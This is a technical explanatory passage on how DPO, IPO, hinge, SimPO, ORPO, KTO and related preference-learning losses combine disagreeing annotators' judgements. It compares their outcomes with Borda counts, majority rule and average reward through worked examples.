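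In one survey question, 5,101 people reported how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four answers that ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers grouped people as Republican (45%), Democratic (48%) or neither (7%). Under equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. The fourth answer, the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average reward. Changing the sampling distribution by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda winner. The respondents were describing their own plans, not judging what a chatbot should write, so the test shows how the rule handles real divisions of opinion but gives little evidence of how often chatbot training goes wrong.

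### Strong preferences reach a ceiling

The Borda result describes how responses rank. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same bias in terms of people. They assume that an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its length or politeness, and that the annotator's weights form a taste vector. The goal is the average taste vector of the population. If the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted model points in the direction of a weighted average instead. Each annotator's weight is the mean, over the pairs in the data, of

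p · (1 − p)

where p is the chance that this annotator picks the first response of a pair. The weight is 0.25 for someone who tosses a coin, 0.09 for someone who is 90% sure and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure. People with strong and consistent views therefore count for less than people who waver.

The formula that Aouad and colleagues derive seems to imply that a very strong preference still counts in the fitted model, but that after a certain point making it stronger has hardly any effect. This is milder than their own conclusion that in the limit the model ignores the annotators who care most. An annotator's total contribution is their weight multiplied by the strength of their taste vector, and the weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to that strength. For annotators whose utility gaps between compared responses have a standard deviation of 1, 5 and 50 points, the contributions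 are about 0.21, 0.38 and 0.40, whereas the true average would count them as 1, 5 and 50.

They also give an example of the harm this ceiling can cause. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response by a single point, and the other 30% prefer another by M points. The first group alone gives the first response a pooled win rate of at least 51.2%, so it gets the higher fitted score whatever the value of M, even though the average loss to the population grows without limit as M increases. Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss function, the sign estimator, which requires preferences to be symmetric around their average.

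The effect comes from learning through comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators reported their utilities as numbers, an ordinary least-squares fit would converge on the average utility of each response, even without knowing which annotator gave which number. This would require people to use the number scale in the same way, and comparisons are attractive partly because they avoid that requirement.

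### The case for the Borda count

The Borda count and the average reward often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they rank responses in the same order when individual departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary carelessness might meet these conditions, but conflicts of taste usually don't, because people who dislike one long answer tend to dislike others.

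Where the two disagree, some people defend the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broad acceptability over intense support from one faction. A medium-length summary is nobody's worst option, whereas a short or long one is the worst option for a large group, so a developer who wanted to avoid offending anyone might well pick medium. The usual objection is that the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

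The ceiling on strong preferences can also be useful, because under the average reward a small group with extreme enough scores can decide what everybody gets. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, although their college-admissions example shows the opposite danger of neglecting people with strong preferences. Comparisons cannot separate how much people care from how consistently they choose, so some suspicion of extreme scores is reasonable.

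But the Borda count does not reliably favour the broadly acceptable response. In the two-group example, y3 is the natural compromise because each group ranks it second, while group A ranks y2 last and group B ranks y1 last. Yet y3 has the lowest Borda count. Group B likes y1 only a little less than y3, so it often chooses y1 over y3, and group A's clear preference for y1 then puts y1 ahead of y3.

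The defence is weaker still when there are only two responses, because the rule then reduces to a majority vote. In the earlier example, 90% of people mildly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. That response has a Borda count of 0.53, against 0.47 for the alternative, and with beta at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would produce it about 92% of the time. The rule gives some protection against responses that many people dislike, but a minority's objection has little effect, however serious it is.

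Under this rule, a response's acceptability also depends on what else the annotators saw. A response can look like a good compromise because the other candidates were poor. The choice of sampling distribution therefore matters to developers who want this kind of compromise, because it determines which responses are compared.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

A single fitted score gives no warning that annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts that y beats y′ with probability

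Φ((μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range for a response suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the annotator was, affects how people score it. The other version replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

The result for a whole dataset is summarised by r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. The rest is variation within responses, which the method attributes to hidden factors. An r² near 1 means that the responses' own qualities explain almost all the variation.

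Their test used HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the data, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. Combining the halves hides which instruction an annotator was following.

| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², fixed set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
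| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a clearly lower r² for the combined data, without any information about which half each comparison came from. Scoring each response by the bottom of its estimated range also made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training.

A developer needs a comparable dataset to judge whether a value is low, because the fixed-scores version gives 0.53 for the harmlessness data and the other version gives the same value for the combined data. The conflict in this test was also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers knew that the data contained two different instructions.

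Distributional preference learning cannot identify the source of the variation either. In the summary-length example, every pooled win rate is close to one half, so the fitted means would be almost equal and r² would be close to zero. A population of indifferent people who choose at random would give the same result. A developer can therefore use the method to find responses to examine, but needs further evidence to determine whether annotators disagree about them.

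### Who gains, who loses and who might exaggerate

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonest voters, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. In the summary-length example, very little dishonesty may be enough to change the result. Members of group A honestly choose long over medium about 95% of the time and over short about 98% of the time. If they chose long every time it was offered and answered honestly otherwise, the Borda count for long would rise to 0.506, ahead of 0.497 for each of the other lengths. DPO would then favour long summaries, and no annotator would have to lie about which response was better.

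Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that nobody can gain from misreporting their preferences if annotators always choose the response they score higher and the choices the model faces after training have the same distribution as the training pairs.

The two results differ partly because annotators whose preferences never waver have no uncertainty to conceal. They also differ in what happens after training. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a system that chooses between two options with the probabilities its fitted scores imply, so its behaviour changes gradually with the votes. By contrast, training with a light penalty pushes most of the probability towards whichever response ranks first, so an annotator can gain a lot from a small exaggeration that changes the order.

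Their main result on pooled training assumes, as Aouad and colleagues do, that utilities are weighted sums of features. Under the same matching of training and deployment, the fitted model gives each person the same expected benefit as a simpler procedure that answers every query by drawing a random annotator and following that annotator's choice. This follows from a version of the balancing condition behind the Borda count. Predicted and observed choices have to match on average for each feature, and under these assumptions each person's welfare depends only on those averages. Annotators' influence is therefore proportional to their share of the labels.

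Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the analysis to 2,387 annotators from the five-country preference data of Zhang, Milli and colleagues. They summarised the responses using 15 features, fitted each annotator's preferences separately and calculated how well each annotator would fare under several training rules. Welfare varied widely under pooled training, and some annotators were worse off than if the model had picked between the two responses at random.

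Some annotators also lost out under the policy with the highest average welfare, so the harm is not specific to the Borda count. Any single policy for people who want opposite things may leave some of them worse off than chance. When the researchers required a minimum level of welfare for every annotator, average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as they raised the minimum. Most of the drop was due to a small number of annotators whose preferences were hard to satisfy without hurting everyone else. The researchers calculated these results from fitted preferences and did not test trained language models, and they do not claim that 15 features capture what people care about.

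## Whether other offline losses change the result

DPO ranks responses by their Borda counts because of the shape of its loss, so a loss with a different shape could settle disagreements differently. Researchers have proposed many alternatives that, like DPO, are offline methods, meaning they train on a fixed set of judgements. Researchers designed most of them to fix other problems, such as overfitting or heavy memory use, and tested few of them on annotators who disagree. For several, the effect of disagreement therefore has to be derived from the loss formula. These derivations, like the Borda result, assume unlimited data and a policy that can give each response any probability.

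### One family of losses

For each comparison, let d be the winning response's implicit reward minus the losing response's. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several offline methods minimise the sum of f(d) over all comparisons and differ only in the convex function f. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that a loss of this kind acts as a voting rule even when developers don't intend it to.

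If a share p of annotators prefers y to z, the pair's average loss is p · f(d) + (1 − p) · f(−d), where d is now s(y) − s(z). The last three columns give the d that minimises this loss for three values of p.

| Method | f(d) | p = 0.503 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−d)) | 0.012 | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| IPO | (d − 1/2)² | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

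On a single pair, all three favour the majority's choice. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, warn against reading too much into this, because a loss that picks the majority's side on every isolated pair can still follow a different rule once several responses compete. The average loss of a pair shows when that happens. It is equal to

½ · (f(d) + f(−d)) − (p − ½) · (f(−d) − f(d))

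The win rate appears only in the last term, where it multiplies f(−d) − f(d), the extra loss for ranking the pair the wrong way round. This extra loss is d for DPO and 2d for IPO. Since d is the difference between two scores, summing the last term over all pairs multiplies each response's score by its Borda count minus one half, weighted by how often the response appears. The labels therefore affect the fit only through the Borda counts. For the hinge loss, the extra loss is also proportional to d while d is between −1 and 1, but not for larger gaps.

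### IPO fits the Borda count itself

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to drop the Bradley-Terry model, so they worked from the pooled win rates, which allow for any mixture of people, and made the average win rate the quantity to maximise:

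Σ π(y) · Borda(y) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the objective of RLHF's last stage with the Borda count in place of the score, so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y) / beta). Nobody has to estimate the Borda counts first, because the squared loss finds them. With f(d) = (d − 1/2)², the average loss of a pair simplifies to

(d − (p − ½))² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the policy, so IPO fits each gap d to p − ½ by least squares. Setting the slope with respect to s(y) to zero gives

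Σ D(z) · (s(y) − s(z)) = Σ D(z) · (p(y over z) − ½)

The left-hand side is s(y) minus the average score, and the right-hand side is Borda(y) − ½. The implicit reward therefore equals the Borda count plus a constant that is the same for every response.

A pooled Borda count is exactly the average of each annotator type's own Borda count, weighted by the type's share of the population. IPO therefore maximises an average utility, in which a type's utility for a response is the rate at which it chooses that response over the alternatives. This rate can't exceed 1 however much the type cares, so IPO still limits how much a strong preference can count, even though it removes the Bradley-Terry assumption.

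The derivation requires the two responses in each pair to be independent draws from the same distribution, a condition that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use in their proof. Developers break this condition if, for example, they always pair one model's output with another's. Suppose that in the two-group example nobody compared y1 with y3. IPO would then fit the two remaining win rates exactly and put y2 ahead of y1 by 0.002, whereas with independent draws and equal sampling it puts y1 ahead by 0.017.

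In the summary-length example, IPO puts medium above the other lengths by 0.003, compared with 0.013 for DPO. The two methods differ mostly in scale. Near an even split, DPO's logistic loss turns a small lead in win rate into a gap four times as large as IPO's squared loss does, so in both examples IPO with beta at 0.25 produces nearly the same policy as DPO with beta at 1. With beta at 0.01, IPO produces the medium summary about 41% of the time, while DPO produces it 64% of the time. A developer who tunes beta to reach a given distance from the reference policy would get much the same policy with either loss.

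The reference policy can hide such small gaps. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the trained model prefers the winner only if IPO's margin outweighs any preference the reference policy has for the loser. If the reference policy produced short summaries twice as often as medium ones, beta would have to fall below about 0.005 under IPO, or 0.018 under DPO, for medium to become the more likely length.

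### Where IPO and DPO really differ

The two losses diverge when win rates approach 0 or 1. If everybody prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite gap between their scores, and DPO moves all the probability to y whatever the value of beta. IPO limits the gap to one half. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and beta at 1, IPO gives y a probability of 62%.

Unanimous pairs are common in training data even when people disagree, because many pairs have only one label. Suppose a tenth of annotators always choose a certain response and the rest never do. If that response appears in five comparisons, it loses all of them 59% of the time. When that happens, DPO would drive its probability towards zero, while IPO would lower it by a limited amount that beta controls. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated both effects in simulations with three possible responses and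 two or three recorded comparisons, without a language model. When large networks are trained, early stopping and shared parameters limit DPO's effect to some degree.

IPO may thus be better than DPO at preserving minority tastes that the data barely covers. There is weaker evidence that it favours a different response overall. In a four-response example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, DPO favoured the first response and IPO the fourth at a beta of 0.1. But the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time and has a Borda count of 0.69 under equal sampling, against 0.50 for the first, so DPO should also favour it once training has converged. The reported difference probably comes from how the small models were sampled or trained.

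Comparisons on larger models also suggest that the choice of loss matters little. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and IPO generally show similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy. However, overall performance is a poor guide to which annotators the model suits.

### How sampling and repeated training affect IPO

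Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied IPO without assuming that one set of scores explains the win rates. They prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the majority winner first in every case, but that whenever a majority winner exists, some distribution suited to that case does. The two-group example fits both results. The majority winner is y2, and IPO ranks it first only when y3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses, the same threshold as for DPO. Finding a suitable distribution requires already knowing the win rates, at least roughly, and Chen and colleagues leave estimating them to later work.

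They also identify when sampling cannot change the order. Whenever y usually beats z and z usually beats x, y's win rate against x must be at least the higher of those two win rates. In the two-group example, y2 beats y1 50.2% of the time and y1 beats y3 57.5% of the time, so y2 would have to beat y3 at least 57.5% of the time, but it does so only 52.0% of the time. The summary-length example meets the condition, so its order never changes.

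Developers often train in rounds, collecting comparisons of the current model's output and sometimes replacing the reference policy with the current model. Small leads then build up. In the summary-length example, IPO gives medium summaries the same lead of 0.003 in every round, however often each length appears. If developers replace the reference policy after each round and beta is 0.01, the share of medium summaries rises from 41% after one round to about 92% after ten. Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse onto one response happens whenever the order is stable in the way just described and no two responses have identical win rates.

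When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy can instead swing back and forth indefinitely. Chen and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which people rated each response on several qualities. For every pair among four responses, they picked one quality at random to decide the win rate, which resembles having annotators who care about different things. They kept 4,924 prompts with a stable order and 118 with a cycle. On the cyclic prompts, the swings tended to grow as the penalty weakened or as the reference policy followed the current model more closely. They calculated these results from tables of win rates and did not train models, but the results suggest that in repeated training these settings matter more than the choice between IPO and DPO, which behave similarly in this analysis.

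### Hinge losses make the most of thin majorities

The hinge loss is zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin, and it grows linearly as the lead falls below that margin. *SLiC-HF* (2023) introduced the best-known hinge-loss method, which compares the log probabilities of the two responses. To keep the model near its starting point, it replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for reproducing a set of target texts. *Cal-DPO* (2024) instead applies the hinge loss to the implicit reward, with a margin of 1, and notes that neither the hinge nor the squared loss needs the Bradley-Terry model.

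For a single pair, the average hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)d while d lies between −1 and 1. This is a straight line in d, so its lowest point is at one end of that range. The majority's choice therefore ends up ahead by the full margin whether it wins 50.3% or 99% of comparisons.

With several responses, the slopes add up. As long as the win rates are not too lopsided, responses with a Borda count above one half move to the top of the margin and those below one half move to the bottom. Under equal sampling, the Borda counts in the two-group example are 0.524 for y1, 0.507 for y2 and 0.468 for y3. The hinge loss therefore ties y1 and y2 one point above y3, and checking the slope in every direction confirms that no other scores give a lower loss. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy produces y1 and y2 each 42% of the time and y3 16% of the time.

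The tie happens to help here, since y2 has the best average reward and DPO ranks it second. The same mechanism does harm in the summary-length example. Only medium, the length with the lowest average reward, has a Borda count above one half, so it moves a full point ahead. With beta at 1, the policy writes medium summaries 58% of the time, compared with 34% for DPO.

Under the hinge loss, a small change in sampling can also cause a large change in score. In the two-group example, y1 ties with y2 for the highest score if y3 makes up slightly more than 1.4% of the responses. If y3's share is slightly below 1.4%, y1's Borda count drops below one half and its score falls by a full margin, to tie with y3. Under DPO or IPO, the same change would move y1's score only slightly.

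An and colleagues classify the logistic, exponential and hinge losses as "Borda-like" and say that each can miss the majority winner. A majority winner always has a Borda count above one half, so when there are only two groups it is always in the top one. But another response can outrank it when some preferences are very strong. For example, one response might beat each of three others 51% of the time, while those three are ordered so that each beats the ones below it 99% of the time. Under equal sampling, the hinge loss puts the strongest of the three a full margin above the majority winner, and DPO and IPO also rank that response first.

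An and colleagues propose smooth losses that aim at other voting rules. One flattens out for large gaps in both directions, so it nearly counts the comparisons a ranking gets wrong. Minimising that count is Kemeny's rule, which selects the majority winner when there is one, provided the model can represent the ranking. In the two examples, Kemeny's rule puts y2 and the medium summary first. A second loss is meant to imitate Copeland's rule, but its proof counts wins by the fitted scores rather than by the annotators' preferences. The flattened part of this loss also seems to reward agreement with individual comparisons, as Kemeny's rule does. The experiments for both losses used synthetic data.

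### SimPO and ORPO change the score

SimPO and ORPO do without the reference policy, so developers need not keep a second model in memory. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, give simplified versions of the scores that the two methods put in place of the implicit reward:

SimPO: s(y) = log π(y) / length(y)

ORPO: s(y) = log(π(y) / (1 − π(y)))

Each also has a scaling constant. Both methods apply the logistic loss to the difference between two scores, so these simplified versions combine annotators exactly as DPO does. The new scores therefore follow the Borda count. The methods differ from DPO in how the scores translate into probabilities.

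SimPO divides the log probability by the number of tokens so that long responses aren't penalised merely for their length. But a small lead per token adds up over a long text. Suppose the only possible responses are short, medium and long summaries of 50, 100 and 200 tokens. The pooled labels in the summary-length example give medium a lead of 0.013 per token, as in DPO. With a scaling constant of 1, the probabilities are about 40%, 57% and 3%. If annotators were evenly split on every pair, the three scores would be equal and the probabilities would be 57%, 32% and 11%. Real models choose among far more than three texts, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

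The full version of SimPO also subtracts a margin m from the gap inside the logistic function. When annotators are almost evenly divided, this multiplies the fitted gap by about (1 + e^m) / 2, which is 1.9 for a margin of 1 and 10.5 for a margin of 3. With a large margin, SimPO therefore behaves more like the hinge loss and exaggerates small majorities.

For a long text, π(y) is so small that the odds in ORPO hardly differ from the probability itself. ORPO also adds a component to the comparison loss that trains the model to reproduce the winning responses, and this matters more for the compromise. A response enters this part of the data whenever it wins, so this component alone would give each response a share proportional to D(y) · Borda(y). In the two-group example with equal sampling, the shares would be 35%, 34% and 31%, which is close to proportional representation by number of wins,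 and no response disappears. However, this component favours the responses that annotators saw most often. If y3 made up 2% of the sampled responses, it would get about 1.8%, and its share would stay below 4% even if everybody preferred it to the other two. When all responses appear equally often, both components favour the Borda order, so ORPO as a whole preserves it.

### KTO asks a different question

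Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from labels on single responses, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO needs no pairs and borrows its value function from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO compares a response's implicit reward s with a reference point z, which depends on the average implicit reward of the current policy. The loss rewards the model for raising s above z when the label is good and for lowering s when the label is bad.

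Let q be the share of annotators who label a response good. If good and bad labels have equal weight, the average loss for that response is

q + (1 − 2q) · σ(s − z)

For a fixed z, the loss falls steadily as s rises if q is above one half, and as s falls if q is below one half. KTO therefore pushes a response up when most people approve of it and down when most disapprove. Weighting approvals and disapprovals unequally moves this threshold, and scores can only go so far because probabilities must sum to 1. The rule resembles approval voting, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, except that it also sets a minimum share of approval.

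KTO's result depends on where people draw the line between good and bad. Suppose everyone in the two-group example approves of any response they score at 4 or more. Then everyone approves of y3, while half approve of y1 and half approve of y2. KTO would favour y3, the compromise that DPO ranks last. If people approved only of scores of 6 or more, nobody would approve of y3. The Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point, so a developer cannot tell from comparison data which of these will happen.

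Developers sometimes create labels for single responses by splitting comparisons, marking each winner good and each loser bad. A response's share of good labels then equals its Borda count. KTO raises responses with a Borda count above one half and lowers those below it, much as the hinge loss does. KTO therefore raises y1 and y2 and lowers y3, and in the other example it raises only the medium summary.

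### Treating disagreement as error

Other methods allow for mistaken labels. Label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO, treats a fraction ε of the labels as reversed and trains on both outcomes of each comparison, with weights 1 − ε and ε. This is equivalent to replacing each win rate p with ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which multiplies its distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. Every Borda count moves towards one half by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. With ε at 0.1, medium's lead over the other summaries drops from 0.013 to 0.010, and a unanimous pair gets a gap of 2.2 instead of an infinite one. Minorities gain the same kind of protection against overfitting as they do from IPO.

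A stricter version estimates the win rate that error-free labels would have shown as (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where p is the observed win rate and ε is the assumed error rate. This pushes win rates away from one half. If 90% of annotators always choose one response and 10% always choose the other, setting ε to 0.1 turns the 90% win rate into 100%, which no longer reflects the minority's preference. When the minority is smaller than the assumed error rate, the corrected win rate exceeds 1, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap between the responses widens.

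Some disagreement is error, as shown by the annotators who reversed their own slight preferences within three days. But if every annotator errs at the same rate, the errors move all the win rates proportionally towards one half and leave the Borda order unchanged. Correcting for them then affects only how strongly the policy follows the ranking, not the ranking itself. The correction is risky because its formula treats errors and firm minority views alike.

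### Two methods called Diverse Preference Learning

Nath and colleagues present their method, Diverse Preference Learning (DPL), as robust to diversity in annotations. Its loss has three parts. The first trains the model to reproduce the preferred response, the second is the comparison loss from ORPO or SimPO, and the third lowers the probability of the rejected response. The weights of these parts vary from pair to pair, depending on how good the two responses are and how much they differ in quality.

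For UltraFeedback, the researchers measured quality by GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10, counting a response as accepted at 7 or above and rejected below 4. All three parts apply in full if one response is accepted and the other rejected, but only the first applies if both are accepted and about equal. About 17% of UltraFeedback pairs have equal ratings, and an ordinary comparison loss has to treat one response in each of these pairs as better. For the Reddit summaries, the researchers used annotators' stated confidence and a measure of how much the two texts differ.

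Diversity here means variation in how strong a preference is, not differences between people. GPT-4 is one rater, and its confidence score does not show whether others would choose the opposite response. Nath and colleagues report that a small model, Phi-3-Mini, did better with DPL than with ORPO, SimPO or KTO when language models and a reward model judged its output. That test cannot show whether DPL serves a divided population better. If two groups held opposite views of a pair and a developer averaged their ratings, the pair could look like a tie, and DPL would stop comparing the responses and train on one of them. Using ratings has some promise because they carry information about strength that comparisons lose, but DPL uses them only to set weights.

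A different paper with nearly the same name, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, argues that the Kullback-Leibler penalty makes trained models overweight majority opinions. Its remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into a part that rewards variety, with weight a, and a part that holds the policy near the reference policy, with weight c. The best policy for a given score r is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(c/a) · exp(r(y) / a). A developer can raise a to spread probability more widely while keeping c fixed. The split does not affect how comparisons combine into r, so a response that pooled training undervalues still gets too low a score, although the model may produce it more often.

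### When the network cannot fit every score

Replacing the loss also doesn't fix the errors that arise when a network can't give every response its own score, such as ranking a response below one that every annotator likes less. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study reward models that compute scores from a response's position in a fixed feature space. They construct a case where two groups of annotators, one twice the size of the other, agree on only one pair of responses, which are almost identical. The fitted model ranks that pair in the opposite order to both groups.

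Their theorem covers every loss that is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and sloped at zero so that it favours the winner. This includes the logistic and squared losses, so IPO doesn't avoid the failure in this setting. The hinge loss is not strictly convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it. More flexible reward models don't necessarily avoid the failure either, since it persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width, if their parameters are bounded. An and colleagues claim that the same losses respect unanimous preferences, but their claims depend on the model being able to represent the required ranking.

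Hollender and Kraiczy had more success by changing the data. Under suitable conditions, a linear reward model preserves unanimous preferences when comparisons cover all directions of the feature space equally and the responses in each pair are equally far apart. It can still contradict a consistent majority, and developers can't easily arrange such data for real text. But the result again suggests that the choice of comparisons affects the compromise at least as much as the choice of loss does.

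### The losses side by side

In the summary-length example, the average reward ranks short and long summaries above medium ones, but no loss in the table below does. The outcomes assume equal sampling and pooled labels.

| Loss | What it fits | Effect of sampling | Two-group example | Summary-length example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the average reward | Average reward | None | y2 first | Short and long tie for first |
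| DPO | Scores in Borda order | Can change the order | y1 first, then y2 | Medium first by 0.013 |
| IPO | Borda count plus a constant | Can change the order | y1 first, then y2 | Medium first by 0.003 |
| Hinge | Two groups, split at a Borda count of one half, if win rates are moderate | Can move a response by a full margin | y1 and y2 tie above y3 | Medium first by a full margin |
| SimPO, no margin | Score per token in Borda order | Can change the order | y1 has the top score; probabilities depend on length | Medium has the top score; probabilities depend on length |
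| ORPO | Borda order, mixed with the number of wins | Also favours responses shown often | y1 first, then y2 | Medium narrowly first |
| KTO, from split comparisons | Whether the Borda count exceeds one half | Can reverse the push on a response | Raises y1 and y2, lowers y3 | Raises medium, lowers the others |
| Label-smoothed DPO | DPO's order with smaller gaps | Can change the order | y1 first, then y2 | Medium first by 0.010 with ε at 0.1 |
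| DPL | Depends on ratings as well as comparisons | Depends on the ratings | Comparisons alone don't determine it | Comparisons alone don't determine it |

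## The sign estimator and its symmetry condition

Aouad and colleagues designed the sign estimator for estimating the average reward of a population whose members disagree. It keeps the usual reward model and pooled labels but replaces the logistic loss with one that counts the comparisons the scores get wrong.

### Counting mistakes

Let d be the winner's score minus the loser's. The new loss, which statisticians call the 0-1 loss, is 0 when d is positive and 1 when it is negative. For a pair in which a share p of annotators prefer y, the average loss is 1 − p if y has the higher score and p if it has the lower one. The average loss is therefore lowest when the majority's choice has the higher score, by any margin. If no ranking can agree with every majority, minimising the loss means overriding thin majorities on rarely sampled pairs first. When each response has its own score and all pairs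 are equally common, minimising the loss is Kemeny's rule, which An and colleagues imitate with their flattened loss.

Farias (2026), in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, a talk on the method, describes it as a repurposing of the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski devised for studying people's choices. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large model. The loss moves in jumps, so it has no slope for training to follow, and the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the jump with a steep curve. Apart from constants, the loss for one comparison becomes

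1 − σ(λ · d)

where λ sets the steepness. The logistic loss is −log σ(d), so the two formulas differ by a logarithm and the factor λ. The logarithm makes the size of a mistake matter. If the winner trails by 1 point, the logistic loss is 1.3, and if it trails by 10 points, the loss is 10. With λ at 15, the new loss is almost exactly 1 in both cases.

The researchers raise λ gradually from 1 to 15 during training. This is necessary because the loss is nearly linear when λ · d is small, and a linear loss depends on the labels only through the Borda counts, as the hinge loss does inside its margin. If λ and the scores both stayed small, the method would reproduce the Borda ranking it is meant to replace.

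### Why a convex loss brings the bias back

In most classification problems, researchers replace the 0-1 loss with a convex one, such as the logistic or hinge loss, because it is much easier to minimise. For one pair, the logistic loss ranks the majority's choice first, as the 0-1 loss does. With many pairs, the usual guarantee of this agreement requires the model to be able to fit all the pooled win rates at once, which it generally can't do for a mixed population. The logistic loss then accepts a worse fit on some pairs to get a better fit on others, which is why it ranks y1 above y2 in the two-group example, against the majority's choice.

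A bigger network does not restore the guarantee. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. They measure the second by adding up the log odds around a cycle of three responses, which gives about −0.23 for the two-group example, whereas any single set of scores would give zero. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but tends to increase the second, because the scores then have to fit more comparisons. On synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They extend the result to DPO.

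Even a perfect fit does not remove the bias, as the summary-length example showed. Switching to the 0-1 loss can help only if the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward.

### When the majority agrees with the average

Aouad and colleagues prove that the majority prefers the response with the higher average score if annotators' deviations from the average are symmetric. For two responses y and y′, let m be the average of annotators' score differences, r_u(y) − r_u(y′), and let e be one annotator's deviation from m. Symmetry means that a deviation of e is exactly as common as a deviation of −e.

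Now match each annotator whose deviation is e with one whose deviation is −e. On average, the two choose y with probability

½ · [σ(m + e) + σ(m − e)]

Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), this equals

½ + ½ · [σ(e + m) − σ(e − m)]

The logistic function is strictly increasing, so the last bracket has the same sign as m and is zero when m is zero. Every matched pair, and therefore the whole population, leans the same way as the average. The proof uses only the shape of the choice curve, so it holds for any value of b that all annotators share.

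Any two groups of equal size meet the condition, because they deviate from the average by the same amount in opposite directions. So does a normal distribution of tastes. The logistic loss can still misestimate the average taste in such cases. Aouad and colleagues construct an example with two features, which we can call detail and humour. Half the annotators give detail a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1. The other half give detail 0 and humour 1. The average annotator values detail and is indifferent to humour. If the feature differences between responses follow independent standard normal distributions, the logistic fit gives humour about 23% as much weight as detail, because the first half have stronger tastes and the logistic loss gives less weight to each unit of a stronger taste. The fitted direction is 13 degrees from the average one, however much data there is. The sign estimator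 correctly gives humour no weight.

Besides symmetry, the proof for a reward model built on features requires the comparisons to include pairs that differ only slightly, in every direction of the feature space. These pairs show where the majority preference switches, and this boundary is the only information the 0-1 loss provides about the direction of the average taste.

Developers can look for violations of the symmetry condition by checking whether majority preferences form a cycle. Under symmetry, the majority always sides with the higher average, and averages cannot form a cycle, so majorities cannot either. A cycle too large to be noise therefore rules out symmetry. The absence of a cycle does not establish symmetry, since the summary-length example has no cycle and is not symmetric.

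### The examples again

In the two-group example, the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair. One ranking (y2, y1, y3) therefore satisfies all three majorities, and the sign estimator recovers it under any sampling distribution that includes every pair. The response that DPO ranks first, however, depends on how often y3 appears.

But the result depends on a very thin majority. Response y2 beats y1 by only 50.2% to 49.8%, because both groups feel strongly and choose almost deterministically. With 1,000 labels for that pair, the observed majority would be correct only about 55% of the time. It would take roughly 225,000 labels to put the lead two standard errors from a tie. A real reward model shares information between prompts, which helps, but polarised groups will still tend to produce close votes.

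It also depends on the groups being equal in size. Suppose group A makes up 52% of annotators instead of 50%. The average reward still favours y2 over y1, by 4.84 to 4.56, but y1 now wins 51.8% of comparisons between the two, so the sign estimator would rank y1 first. It would keep making this mistake until group A's share reached about 54.5%, when the average reward would also favour y1.

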